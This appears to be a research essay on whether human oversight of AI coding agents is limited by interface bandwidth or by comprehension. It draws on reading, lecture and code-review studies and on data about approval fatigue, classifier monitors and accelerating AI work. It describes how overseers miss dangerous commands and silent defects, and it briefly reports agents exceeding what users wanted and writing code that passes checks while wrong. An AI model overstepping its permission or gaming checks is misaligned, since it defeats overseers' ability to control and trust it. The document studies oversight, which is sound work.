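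A faster output channel makes a large difference to someone who can't speak or move. If a developer with ALS fully understands a change but needs several minutes to spell out one objection, channel bandwidth limits her oversight. An implant that let her communicate at 56 words a minute could allow her to take part in review again.

An able-bodied developer would gain much less. The 500-character rejection she sends after a twenty-minute review takes nearly two minutes to type at the average speed, about 38 seconds to dictate, and 77 seconds at the record speed for a speech implant. Even an implant that produced the text instantly would save her only about 38 seconds over dictating.

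Jiang expects implants to follow this pattern of large early gains and small later ones. Bypassing a damaged nerve or a slow hand helps at once, but the user still has to form each intention and confirm that the device has read it correctly. The brain also prepares words that a person never decides to say and actions that they then call off. The more of this activity a device can read, the more the user has to accept or reject. An overseer can't skip that step, because the device could otherwise record a passing inclination to approve as an approval before the overseer has finished judging.

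Implants that send information into the brain are even further from helping her. Zheng and Meister cite a 2020 review which found that, after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. Later devices have restored some reading but still fall far short of a healthy eye. For blind users, Zheng and Meister suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud, which needs no surgery and delivers information at a rate a listener can use. But a sighted developer can already read the diff faster than anyone could read it to her.

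## Whether people still understand when material arrives faster

Bit rates mostly describe people working at their own pace. Other researchers have sped up the delivery and then tested what people understood. These experiments come close to raising bandwidth while changing nothing else, which would test whether bandwidth or comprehension is the limit.

### Reading faster

*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner et al., 2016) reviewed the research on speed reading and found that readers trade accuracy for speed. Someone who reads about 250 words a minute is unlikely to reach 500 or 750 and still understand the text as well. Skimming gives moderate comprehension, which is enough for a reader who only wants the gist. To read faster without losing understanding, people have to become more skilled with the language, for example by learning more words, which improves their own ability rather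 than the channel.

Some speed-reading apps try to save the time a reader's eyes normally spend jumping along each line and sometimes back again. They flash one word at a time in the same spot so the eyes can stay still.

Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014), in *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, tested how well people understand text they can't reread. Participants read ordinary text on a display that masked each word as soon as their eyes had passed it. They understood less than people who could reread. The experiment didn't force anyone to read faster, so displays that show one word at a time probably reduce comprehension even at a comfortable pace.

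People can recognise words and put a sentence together at two or three times normal reading speed. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) cites experiments in which people recalled sentences and answered questions about them when each word appeared for only 80 to 200 milliseconds, or 300 to 750 words a minute. People start to have trouble when they have to connect many sentences. A developer reading a diff has to make such connections constantly, because a line near the bottom often explains one near the top.

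### Lectures at up to two and a half times normal speed

Recorded lectures give the interface camp its best evidence. Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in double time*, randomly assigned 231 students to watch two lectures, one on valuing property and one on the Roman Empire, at one of four speeds. The students couldn't pause or take notes. They answered 20 questions on each lecture straight afterwards and another 20 at least a week later.

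| Speed | Words per minute | Time for both lectures | Correct straight afterwards (%) | Correct after the delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 162 | 27 min 23 s | 65 | 59 |
| 1.5 times | 242 | 18 min 18 s | 60 | 54 |
| 2 times | 324 | 13 min 42 s | 62 | 53 |
| 2.5 times | 405 | 10 min 57 s | 55 | 50 |

Another 123 students took the tests without seeing the lectures and got 41% right, so only points above 41% reflect learning from the lectures. On the immediate test, students who watched at normal speed scored 24 points above that baseline, compared with 21 at double speed and 14 at two and a half times normal speed. Students at double speed learned nearly as much in half the time, and only the fastest group did reliably worse than the group at normal speed.

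The experiment had fewer than 60 students at each speed, so it could easily have missed a small loss. Scores at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed were 3 to 6 points lower than at normal speed. A 2025 meta-analysis pooled 24 such studies and found a moderate to large loss at double speed. In *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time*, Moul (2025) quotes the researchers calling the losses at 1.25 and 1.5 times small. Neither loss was statistically significant by itself. In ScienceAlert, the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce illustrated the results with a class that averages 75%. Playing the lecture at 1.5 times normal speed would lower that average by about 2 points, and playing it at 2.5 times would lower it by 17.

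Individual studies have found both larger and smaller losses than this average. In one experiment in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions*, Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found no loss even at 2.5 times normal speed, while medical students in another team's study did worse at 1.5 times. The difficulty of the material probably explains some of the disagreement. Age also matters, since people aged 61 to 94 lost more than young adults did.

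### Where the slack comes from and where it ends

The most likely reason for the slack is that people talk more slowly than listeners can understand. The lecturers spoke at about 160 words a minute, and playing the lectures at 1.5 times normal speed raised that to 242, close to the 240 or so at which people read non-fiction. If this explanation is right, speeding up a recording only brings listeners to the pace at which people already read, so a developer who reads her agent's reports doesn't have this slack.

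*The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* cites a finding that young adults' minds wander less during faster lectures, which probably makes up for some of what they miss because of the speed.

Working memory, the small store in which people hold new information while they connect it to other information, seems to limit how fast they can follow speech. When words arrive before a listener has dealt with the earlier ones, some never reach long-term memory. Murphy and colleagues cite older research in which comprehension began to fall at around 275 words a minute when people listened without pictures. They suggest that slides may help viewers cope with higher speeds.

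In *When Fast Becomes Too Fast*, Chung, Nam and Hong (2026) tested the memory explanation by tracking the eyes of 38 young adults who watched six-minute Korean videos at speeds from 0.75 to 2 times normal. As the speed rose, viewers with a large working memory showed signs of greater mental effort and remembered just as much. Viewers with a smaller working memory remembered less at high speed, and their eyes showed no rise in effort, which the researchers interpret as shallow processing. All the viewers had the same screen and sound, so the difference came from the viewers. The study was small, but it favours the view that comprehension is the limit.

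Murphy and colleagues ran another experiment that favours it. They compared 106 students who watched a lecture either once at normal speed or twice at double speed, which takes the same time. Those who watched twice did no better. Students did do better on a delayed test when they watched a second time immediately before it than when they had watched only once, a week earlier, but the material was also fresher in their minds.

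Speed can also affect how much people believe what they are told. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing* (2026), people who watched the news at double speed rated their own understanding at 6.1 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for those who watched at normal speed. They also rated the same news less credible, at 7.0 instead of 8.7. An overseer who speeds up an agent's spoken report might therefore doubt it more, regardless of the quality of the work.

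Blind people who listen to text through a speech synthesiser show the largest gain. Hertrich, Dietrich and Ackermann (2013), in *How can audiovisual pathways enhance the temporal resolution of time-compressed speech*, report that they can learn to follow more than 16 syllables a second, compared with about 6 in ordinary speech, so practice can raise the limit on decoding speech nearly threefold. It is less clear how well such listeners follow a long argument at that speed. In *Training of ultra-fast speech comprehension induces functional reorganization of the central-visual system*, for instance, five blind people and one sighted person practised for about six months, and the researchers tested them on sentences.

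### Finding defects at different speeds

Checking work is closer to what an overseer does. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of records covering 371 and 246 programs. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which people review their own designs and code and log the defects. Review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after the researchers accounted for the developer's ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

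A developer who reviews 200 lines of code an hour spends 18 seconds on each. If a line contains ten words and symbols, reading it at 250 words a minute takes 2.4 seconds. A device that put each line into her head instantly would save those 2.4 seconds, so she could review about 230 lines an hour, 15% more. Karpathy's 1,000-line diff would take her about 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of 5 hours.

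Sellers of code-reviewing tools who studied reviews at the technology company Cisco give similar advice in CMCrossroads, recommending a pace of fewer than 500 lines an hour and ideally no more than 200 lines at a sitting. According to a summary on Mike Conley's blog, 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average.

Conley also reports that reviewers found defects at a roughly steady rate per hour, however much code they had in front of them, until they tired after about an hour. The result puzzled him, but if it is right, a reviewer who goes through twice as much code in an hour finds the same number of defects and so misses a larger share of them.

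Students who watched lectures at double speed learned about 1.75 times as much per minute as students at normal speed, and those at 2.5 times speed learned about 1.5 times as much. A student with too many lectures to watch would therefore learn more in total by speeding them up, though less from each one. On the Cisco figures, however, a reviewer with too much code seems to gain nothing by going faster.

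One weakness of those figures is that the reviewers chose their own speeds. They would hurry through code that looked simple, and simple code probably contains fewer defects. The Cisco researchers also counted the defects that reviewers found but not the ones they missed. Kemerer and Paulk have better data on both points, though they didn't assign speeds at random either, and their developers were reviewing code they had written themselves. Someone reviewing an agent's code starts with less knowledge of it and may need more time.

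Later research has not settled how much of the effect is due to speed. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) used records from courses in the same method and found that design reviews caught 53% of design defects, a somewhat smaller share than Kemerer and Paulk had found, but it didn't compare reviewing speeds. Rigby and his co-authors (2020) re-examined the link between poor reviews and defects that appear after release. They found that changes reviewers hadn't discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects, and that this history helped to explain the later defects. A file's history could also distort a comparison of fast and slow reviews. A proper test would plant the same defects in the same code and assign each reviewer a speed.

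### Harder decisions on the same screen

A researcher can also make the decision harder instead of changing the speed of delivery, while keeping the display the same. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, did this with content moderation, the job of deciding which posts break a website's rules. He showed each of 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts next to a hate speech policy and asked them to click on the post in each pair that was more likely to violate it. The posts all had the same layout but differed in whether they contained a slur, which slur it was, and details such as the topic, the author's apparent race and the number of likes.

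Many pairs were easy because one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other. When both posts had the same slur, or neither had one, people took 31% longer. They took 69% longer on pairs without any slurs than on pairs in which one post had a racist slur and the other had none.

Difficulty can explain these differences, but the display can't, because it was the same for easy and hard pairs. Some of the extra time probably went on reading, though. Someone who sees a racist slur in only one post can decide at once and ignore the likes and replies, but someone who sees the same slur in both has to look at them. An interface that made those details easier to find might save a little of that time.

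The experiment also doesn't show how people divided their time between reading, thinking and clicking in a typical decision. If reading took most of the time on every pair, a better display could still speed up all their decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether the longer decisions were better either, because the task had no correct answers.

Davidson gave the same pairs to six AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their reasoning was 51% to 306% longer when both posts had the same slur or neither had one. Eye and mouse movements can't explain this difference in the models, so it is a further sign that the choice itself was harder. The length of the models' reasoning correlated strongly with the time people took when Davidson averaged the results by the combination of slurs (0.85 to 0.93), but only weakly for single decisions (0.15 to 0.19).

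*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes using this link to protect overseers' time on submarines, where crews would have to review an AI's reasoning about possible cyberattacks while it arrives faster than anyone can read it. The system would use the length of the reasoning to help estimate how long a review will take, then choose between a full check, a look at the riskiest step, and no human review. But Davidson timed people judging posts, not reading a model's reasoning. And because the correlations for single decisions are so low, the estimate would probably be more useful for planning a whole shift than for any one alert.

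### From following a lecture to finding a mistake

People have listened to spoken material at about one and a half times normal speed with almost no loss of understanding, and young people listening to fairly easy lectures may manage twice normal speed. Readers of connected text are unlikely even to double their speed without losing understanding. There is no evidence in the code review studies that reviewers can go faster and still catch the same share of defects.

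Even the gain for lectures may not fully apply to oversight. Students were tested only on what the lecturer had said, whereas an overseer also has to notice what is false or missing. Suppose an agent gives the developer a spoken report on the password change at 1.5 times normal speed. She might remember that reset codes expire after ten minutes and that the tests passed, but she would have less time to notice that the agent never said where the program stores the codes. The safe speed for an overseer could therefore well be lower than for a student.

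Students in the experiments also couldn't pause or go back, but the developer can, so her losses should be smaller. If she spends five minutes of her twenty-minute review listening to the agent's report, playing it at 1.5 times normal speed saves her 1 minute and 40 seconds, or about 8% of the review. A written report would save her about as much time, and she could reread the sentence that worried her.

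## What limits people who supervise AI agents today

People who oversee AI agents at work can usually reread anything that worries them, but many never read it in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents wear down the attention and skill that oversight depends on, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, so its argument depends on the studies it cites. Those studies and some newer ones show how reviews go wrong even when the reviewer has a good screen and a quick way to answer.

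### Approving commands without reading them

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

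A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier that checks each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

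The command was on the screen and one click would have stopped it, so channel bandwidth can't explain this failure. Declining attention explains part of it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and they probably hadn't forgotten what a dangerous command looks like. But most testers approved the command even early on. They may have treated the prompts as a formality or failed to recognise the danger. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk, so people protecting their own code might do better.

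Claude Code users look harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of the individual commands. By Shannon's measure, an answer to a plan carries about 0.96 bits of information, and an answer to a permission prompt for a command carries about 0.19. Some plan rejections must be matters of taste, since a developer can reject a sound plan because she prefers another design. Still, people seem more willing to engage with a question when they have their own view of the answer.

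In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace the prompts with the classifier by default on most individual and team plans, so users no longer review the commands it handles. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic called that arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

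Approval fatigue resembles the older problem of alarm fatigue. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and reported that 83% were false alarms. Ignoring whole classes of alert is sensible under those conditions, but it means missing any real threat that triggers one of those alerts.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

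Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

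Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the figures less favorably and says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Neither figure measures attention. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but not how many mistakes they had already missed. Users who have switched off the prompts can't object by refusing one, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

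Claude itself classified users' reasons for interrupting the agent. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Delay evidently bothers people, but they step in more often because they know something the agent doesn't.

People were also less involved in complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step becomes less practical.

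### Trusting the plan and the tests

Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged an agent's work by its plan. They often put a lot of effort into drafting the plan with the agent, then assumed the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." A plan is much easier to check than code because it is short and written in ordinary language, but it describes only what the agent intends to do. The plan for the password change could correctly specify that codes expire after ten minutes, while the finished program still accepts a code at the exact moment of expiry.

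Other developers took passing tests as a sign that the code was right, because reading test results is much quicker than reading code. One thought nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. But unlike a formal proof that covers every input, a test tries only the cases someone thought of. If the agent writes both the tests and the code, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

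Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when code passes automatic checks but is wrong. They gave 36 programmers six small Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

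Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not resolve, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The people supervising the agent could reread the requirements, inspect and run the code, and question the agent, which was all they needed to find the defect. Some ran only generic checks, and others never tried anything that could have exposed it. A few produced evidence of the defect but misread it, which is a failure of comprehension rather than attention.

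Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. But participants also spent a larger share of the successful reviews not typing, 62% compared with 43%, which fits with people stopping to read and think.

### A day's review at 45 times the code

People take these shortcuts partly because there is so much to check. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

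The report gives a ratio rather than a number of lines. At that ratio, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. The table assumes that someone has to review every line at 200 lines an hour, the careful pace from the code review studies, and that each engineer reviews as much as she contributes. The last column counts only the 15.6 seconds per line spent working out whether it is right, and excludes the 2.4 seconds spent reading it.

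| Case | Lines to review a day | Hours of review | Hours if reading took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2026, people review everything | 4,500 | 22.5 | 19.5 |
| 2026, people review a tenth | 450 | 2.25 | 1.95 |

The exact hours depend on the assumptions. If engineers wrote only 30 lines a day in 2024, full review would now take 6.75 hours, still most of a working day. Agents may write longer programs than people would, or more routine code that needs less care. But engineers may review an agent's unfamiliar code more slowly than 200 lines an hour.

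An interface that made reading instantaneous would save three of the 22.5 hours. Reviewing only a tenth of the code would save more than 20 hours, but a person or a tool has to choose which tenth. If the choice is random and reviewers find half the defects in what they read, they catch 5% of all defects. If a tool could choose a tenth that contained 90% of the serious defects, reviewers would catch 45% of all serious defects.

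The engineer would then depend on the tool for everything she didn't see. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. An engineer who is responsible for 4,500 lines but has time to read only 450 is in roughly that position, unless she has good evidence that the sorting works.

### Skill that fades with use

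Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues, in Mitchell and colleagues' summary, that operators lose skill and awareness as a machine takes over more of the work. The machine handles the routine cases that used to keep operators in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult ones, so they are least prepared when their help is most needed.

Evidence of such losses comes from several fields. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which doctors performed colonoscopies with AI assistance routinely for several months. When they then worked without it, they found significantly fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. People who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. People who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of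 their own text and continued to do worse when they later wrote without help.

Margondai and colleagues call this pattern "convergent rather than conclusive". The colonoscopy study was observational, so something else may have changed over those months, and people with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more to begin with. People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them, but this doesn't help a developer who has to take over from a failing agent that afternoon and has no time to practise.

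The experiment with silent defects shows why a loss of skill would matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are uncertain because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill seems to help an overseer, but a developer who delegates her programming gets less practice at it. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

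If that happens widely, a faster interface could speed up the loss of understanding that Lin and colleagues describe, by making delegation more convenient.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the AI systems, since training on a tired overseer's approvals would reward work that is fluent and easy to skim.

### Less delay or more pauses

Interaction models, which let a person and an AI system talk without taking turns, would remove the waits between a person and an agent, whereas Mitchell et al. and Lin et al. would add pauses. The system might have the developer record her own view first, and at a risky step it might ask which assumption her approval depends on. She could also choose when to see the agent's answer, or do some tasks without it to stay in practice.

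Waiting for an agent harms people's attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. The agent was slow, so many of them wanted to do something else while it ran, but coming back to check its work was cumbersome. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A faster agent might keep such people on task, but they would have less time to follow each step.

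However, pausing an agent doesn't make people think about what they are approving. Claude Code's permission prompts stopped the work before each command, and people clicked through them. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this danger, and would save approvals for decisions that need human judgment and group related actions for review together. This fits with people rejecting plans much more often than commands. But Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to curb overreliance, and every pause adds to the time people spend reviewing each day, which may already be too long.

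They also suggest planting known mistakes in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or retrain. The silent-defect experiment gives some idea of how often mistakes might need to be planted. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if vigilance fades after one task with correct code, an occasional planted mistake won't sustain it.

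Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but feedback on missed mistakes could help more than extra prompts.

Removing delay and adding pauses needn't conflict if they apply at different moments. The developer benefits from quick answers while she is investigating the password change. When she is about to approve it, asking her to explain what happens at the moment of expiry might make her notice that she doesn't know. Nobody has yet tested this combination on people supervising agents.

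### Trials of better displays

Supporters of better interfaces can argue that poor displays cause much of this failure. A permission prompt shows one command at a time, and agents' logs are long and repetitive. In the Python tasks, people found the defect when a failed check pointed to it. This only partly supports their case, because the checks had to detect the defect before the screen could show it.

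Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran one of the few series of trials to measure whether new displays help people catch an agent's errors. Using Magentic-UI's existing display, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

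The researchers then made three displays by hand and asked 12 people to judge finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong. One display was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a written explanation with links to the evidence. The third listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers (%) | Correct judgments overall (%) | Average time (seconds) |
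|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 57 | 391 |
| Explanation with links | 52 | 63 | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65 | 77 | 525 |

Each display came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. But the comments suggest another reason the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, much as the developers had trusted a sensible plan. The list of assumptions gave people something specific to dispute. It made the agent's work easier to understand rather than increasing bandwidth, and people spent longer with it.

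Showing less can also help a machine reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When the designers tried including those explanations along with the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse. They think the shorter record was easier to read and reduced the influence of the agent's framing on the decision.

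For the last trial, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another group of 12. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers didn't count as a meaningful improvement, though a trial this small could have missed a moderate one.

If people can work faster with the same accuracy, they can oversee more, which is good evidence that displays matter. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough. In the last trial, however, when people missed an error with the new interface, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A developer who feels sure of a faulty change has little reason to look again or ask a colleague.

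## Fixed interface gains against compounding AI speed

A better display or a faster implant raises an overseer's capacity once. If the amount of AI work she has to judge keeps doubling, that gain, however large, only delays the point at which she falls behind. A short calculation shows how long the delay is.

### How much time a gain buys

Suppose the work takes up $W_0$ hours of her day now and doubles every $D$ months. After $t$ months it takes up

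$$W(t) = W_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

hours. She falls behind when that exceeds the $C$ hours she has, which happens after $D\log_2(C/W_0)$ months. An interface that makes her $k$ times faster is worth as much as $k$ times the hours, so the delay it buys is

$$D\log_2\frac{kC}{W_0} - D\log_2\frac{C}{W_0} = D\log_2 k$$

The delay depends only on the doubling time and the size of the gain, because her hours and her starting workload cancel out. If the work doubles every six months, a tenfold gain gives a delay of about 20 months and a thousandfold gain about 60, so making the gain a hundred times as large only triples the delay.

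An overseer who is already behind gets less than the full 20-month delay from a tenfold gain. In the estimate based on Anthropic's 45-fold increase, the engineer would need 22.5 hours a day to review all her code. A tenfold gain would cut that to 2.25 hours, but eleven months later she would need eight hours again, a full working day. She would lose the other nine months because her review load already exceeded a working day before the gain.

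The six-month doubling time is an assumption. A 45-fold rise over about two years implies a doubling every four to five months, and growth at that pace would offset a tenfold interface gain in 13 to 17 months.

### What share of the work is input and output

The gain $k$ has a ceiling. Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, limits what anyone can achieve by speeding up one part of a job. If input and output take up a share $p$ of the overseer's time, and a new interface makes them $s$ times faster, her whole job gets faster by a factor of

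$$k = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even a perfect interface, which would cut input and output time to zero, would speed up review by at most a factor of $1/(1-p)$. The table applies this limit to a twenty-minute review when the work doubles every six months.

| Share of time on input and output | Largest possible gain | Delay (months) | Thinking time in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 | 16 minutes |
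| 50% | 2 times | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 10 times | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 60 | 1.2 seconds |

The dispute about bandwidth is therefore a dispute about $p$, and both camps can be right because $p$ differs between people. An implant could make overseers a thousand times faster only if a twenty-minute review contained 1.2 seconds of thinking. At the careful pace of 200 lines of code an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line, 2.4 of them reading, so $p$ is about 13% and a perfect interface offsets little more than a month of growth in AI speed. But if a developer with ALS understands a change in two minutes and then needs 18 to spell out her objection, her $p$ is 90%.

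Amdahl's law treats the thinking time as fixed. A list of the agent's assumptions, or a critic that points to the faulty line, might shorten that time and so allow a greater speedup than the law's limit. Those gains would come from legibility rather than bandwidth.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, has applied similar reasoning to an AI company. If everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a fixed limit. If that other work used to take half the time, the limit is double the original output. Anthropic's engineers have far more than doubled their output, so AI must be speeding up much of the other work, or people must be reviewing a smaller share of what they ship. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

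### The least bandwidth a controller needs

The strongest theoretical support for the bandwidth view comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on course. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues ask how few bits per second a controller can receive and still keep a system stable. For linear systems, where doubling an error doubles its effects, the data-rate theorem gives this minimum.

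If a controller balancing a pole receives measurements only through a slow link, it can estimate the pole's tilt only to within some range. If errors double every second as the pole falls, that range doubles every second too. One bit can halve the range by indicating which half contains the tilt. At exactly 1 bit per second, the range stays the same size, so the controller needs more than 1 bit per second to shrink it. If errors double every hundredth of a second, it needs more than 100 bits per second.

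A system can go wrong in several independent ways. If the errors of kind $i$ multiply by $\lambda_i$ every second, the controller needs a rate of

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits per second. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with more general versions of the theorem. It credits Nair and Evans, and also Sahai and Mitter, with similar theorems for systems disturbed by noise. The sum includes only errors that grow by themselves, and as *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes, the minimum depends on nothing else about the system. A controller can ignore whatever settles down without help. Extra bandwidth above the minimum has its uses too. Zampieri and co-authors (2007), in *Feedback control under data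 rate constraints*, describe how the data rate also affects how soon a system gets close to its target.

Stabilizing a system whose errors keep growing requires a minimum rate of information, which a cleverer controller can't reduce. If people act on about 10 bits per second, nobody can stabilize by hand a system whose errors double more than ten times a second. If that limit lies in the person, a faster channel wouldn't help.

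The theorem also assumes that the controller already has a model of how errors grow, what each measurement means and which correction will work. Later research has relaxed this assumption a little. The 2014 paper covers systems whose parameters are known only approximately, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) covers one that grows unpredictably. But in both cases the controller still has the right equations and can recognise an error.

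Applying the theorem to AI oversight is only an analogy, because nobody has an equation for how a misunderstanding spreads through a program or an agreed unit for measuring it. If the analogy holds, only information about what is going wrong counts. When half the changes are faulty, a reviewer who is right about three changes in four provides 0.19 bits of this information per verdict. At one verdict every twenty minutes, she provides just over half a bit an hour, regardless of how much data her screen displays.

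### METR's estimate of faster progress

The delay formula assumes a constant doubling time, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence that it may be getting shorter. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

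The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's own help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Using public data, the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

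If the work to be judged grows in step with capabilities, twice the pace means half the doubling time. A tenfold interface gain would then offset 10 months of growth instead of 20, or about 14 months if the pace has risen only 1.4 times. These estimates are rough because an index of benchmark scores doesn't measure how much work reaches an overseer.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that the acceleration could feed on itself, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Suppose each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from six months. The time for all future doublings together would be

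$$6 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{6}{1 - 0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

A thousandfold gain would give 39 months of delay, and no gain could give more than 60. The 10% figure is only illustrative, and nothing can keep doubling forever. But if AI progress speeds itself up for even a few years, the delay formula overstates how much time interface gains provide.

Outsiders can't check how likely that is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. Human review could be a bottleneck. If a company let nothing proceed without a person's approval,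 its AI work could go no faster than its reviewers, so the forecast of rapid compounding already assumes that people will check less.

Naam (2026) challenges the compounding premise in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares benchmark-based forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on the real tasks their AI completes. At 80% reliability, the benchmarks suggest the models can handle tasks 33 times as long as they manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as they manage inside Google. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

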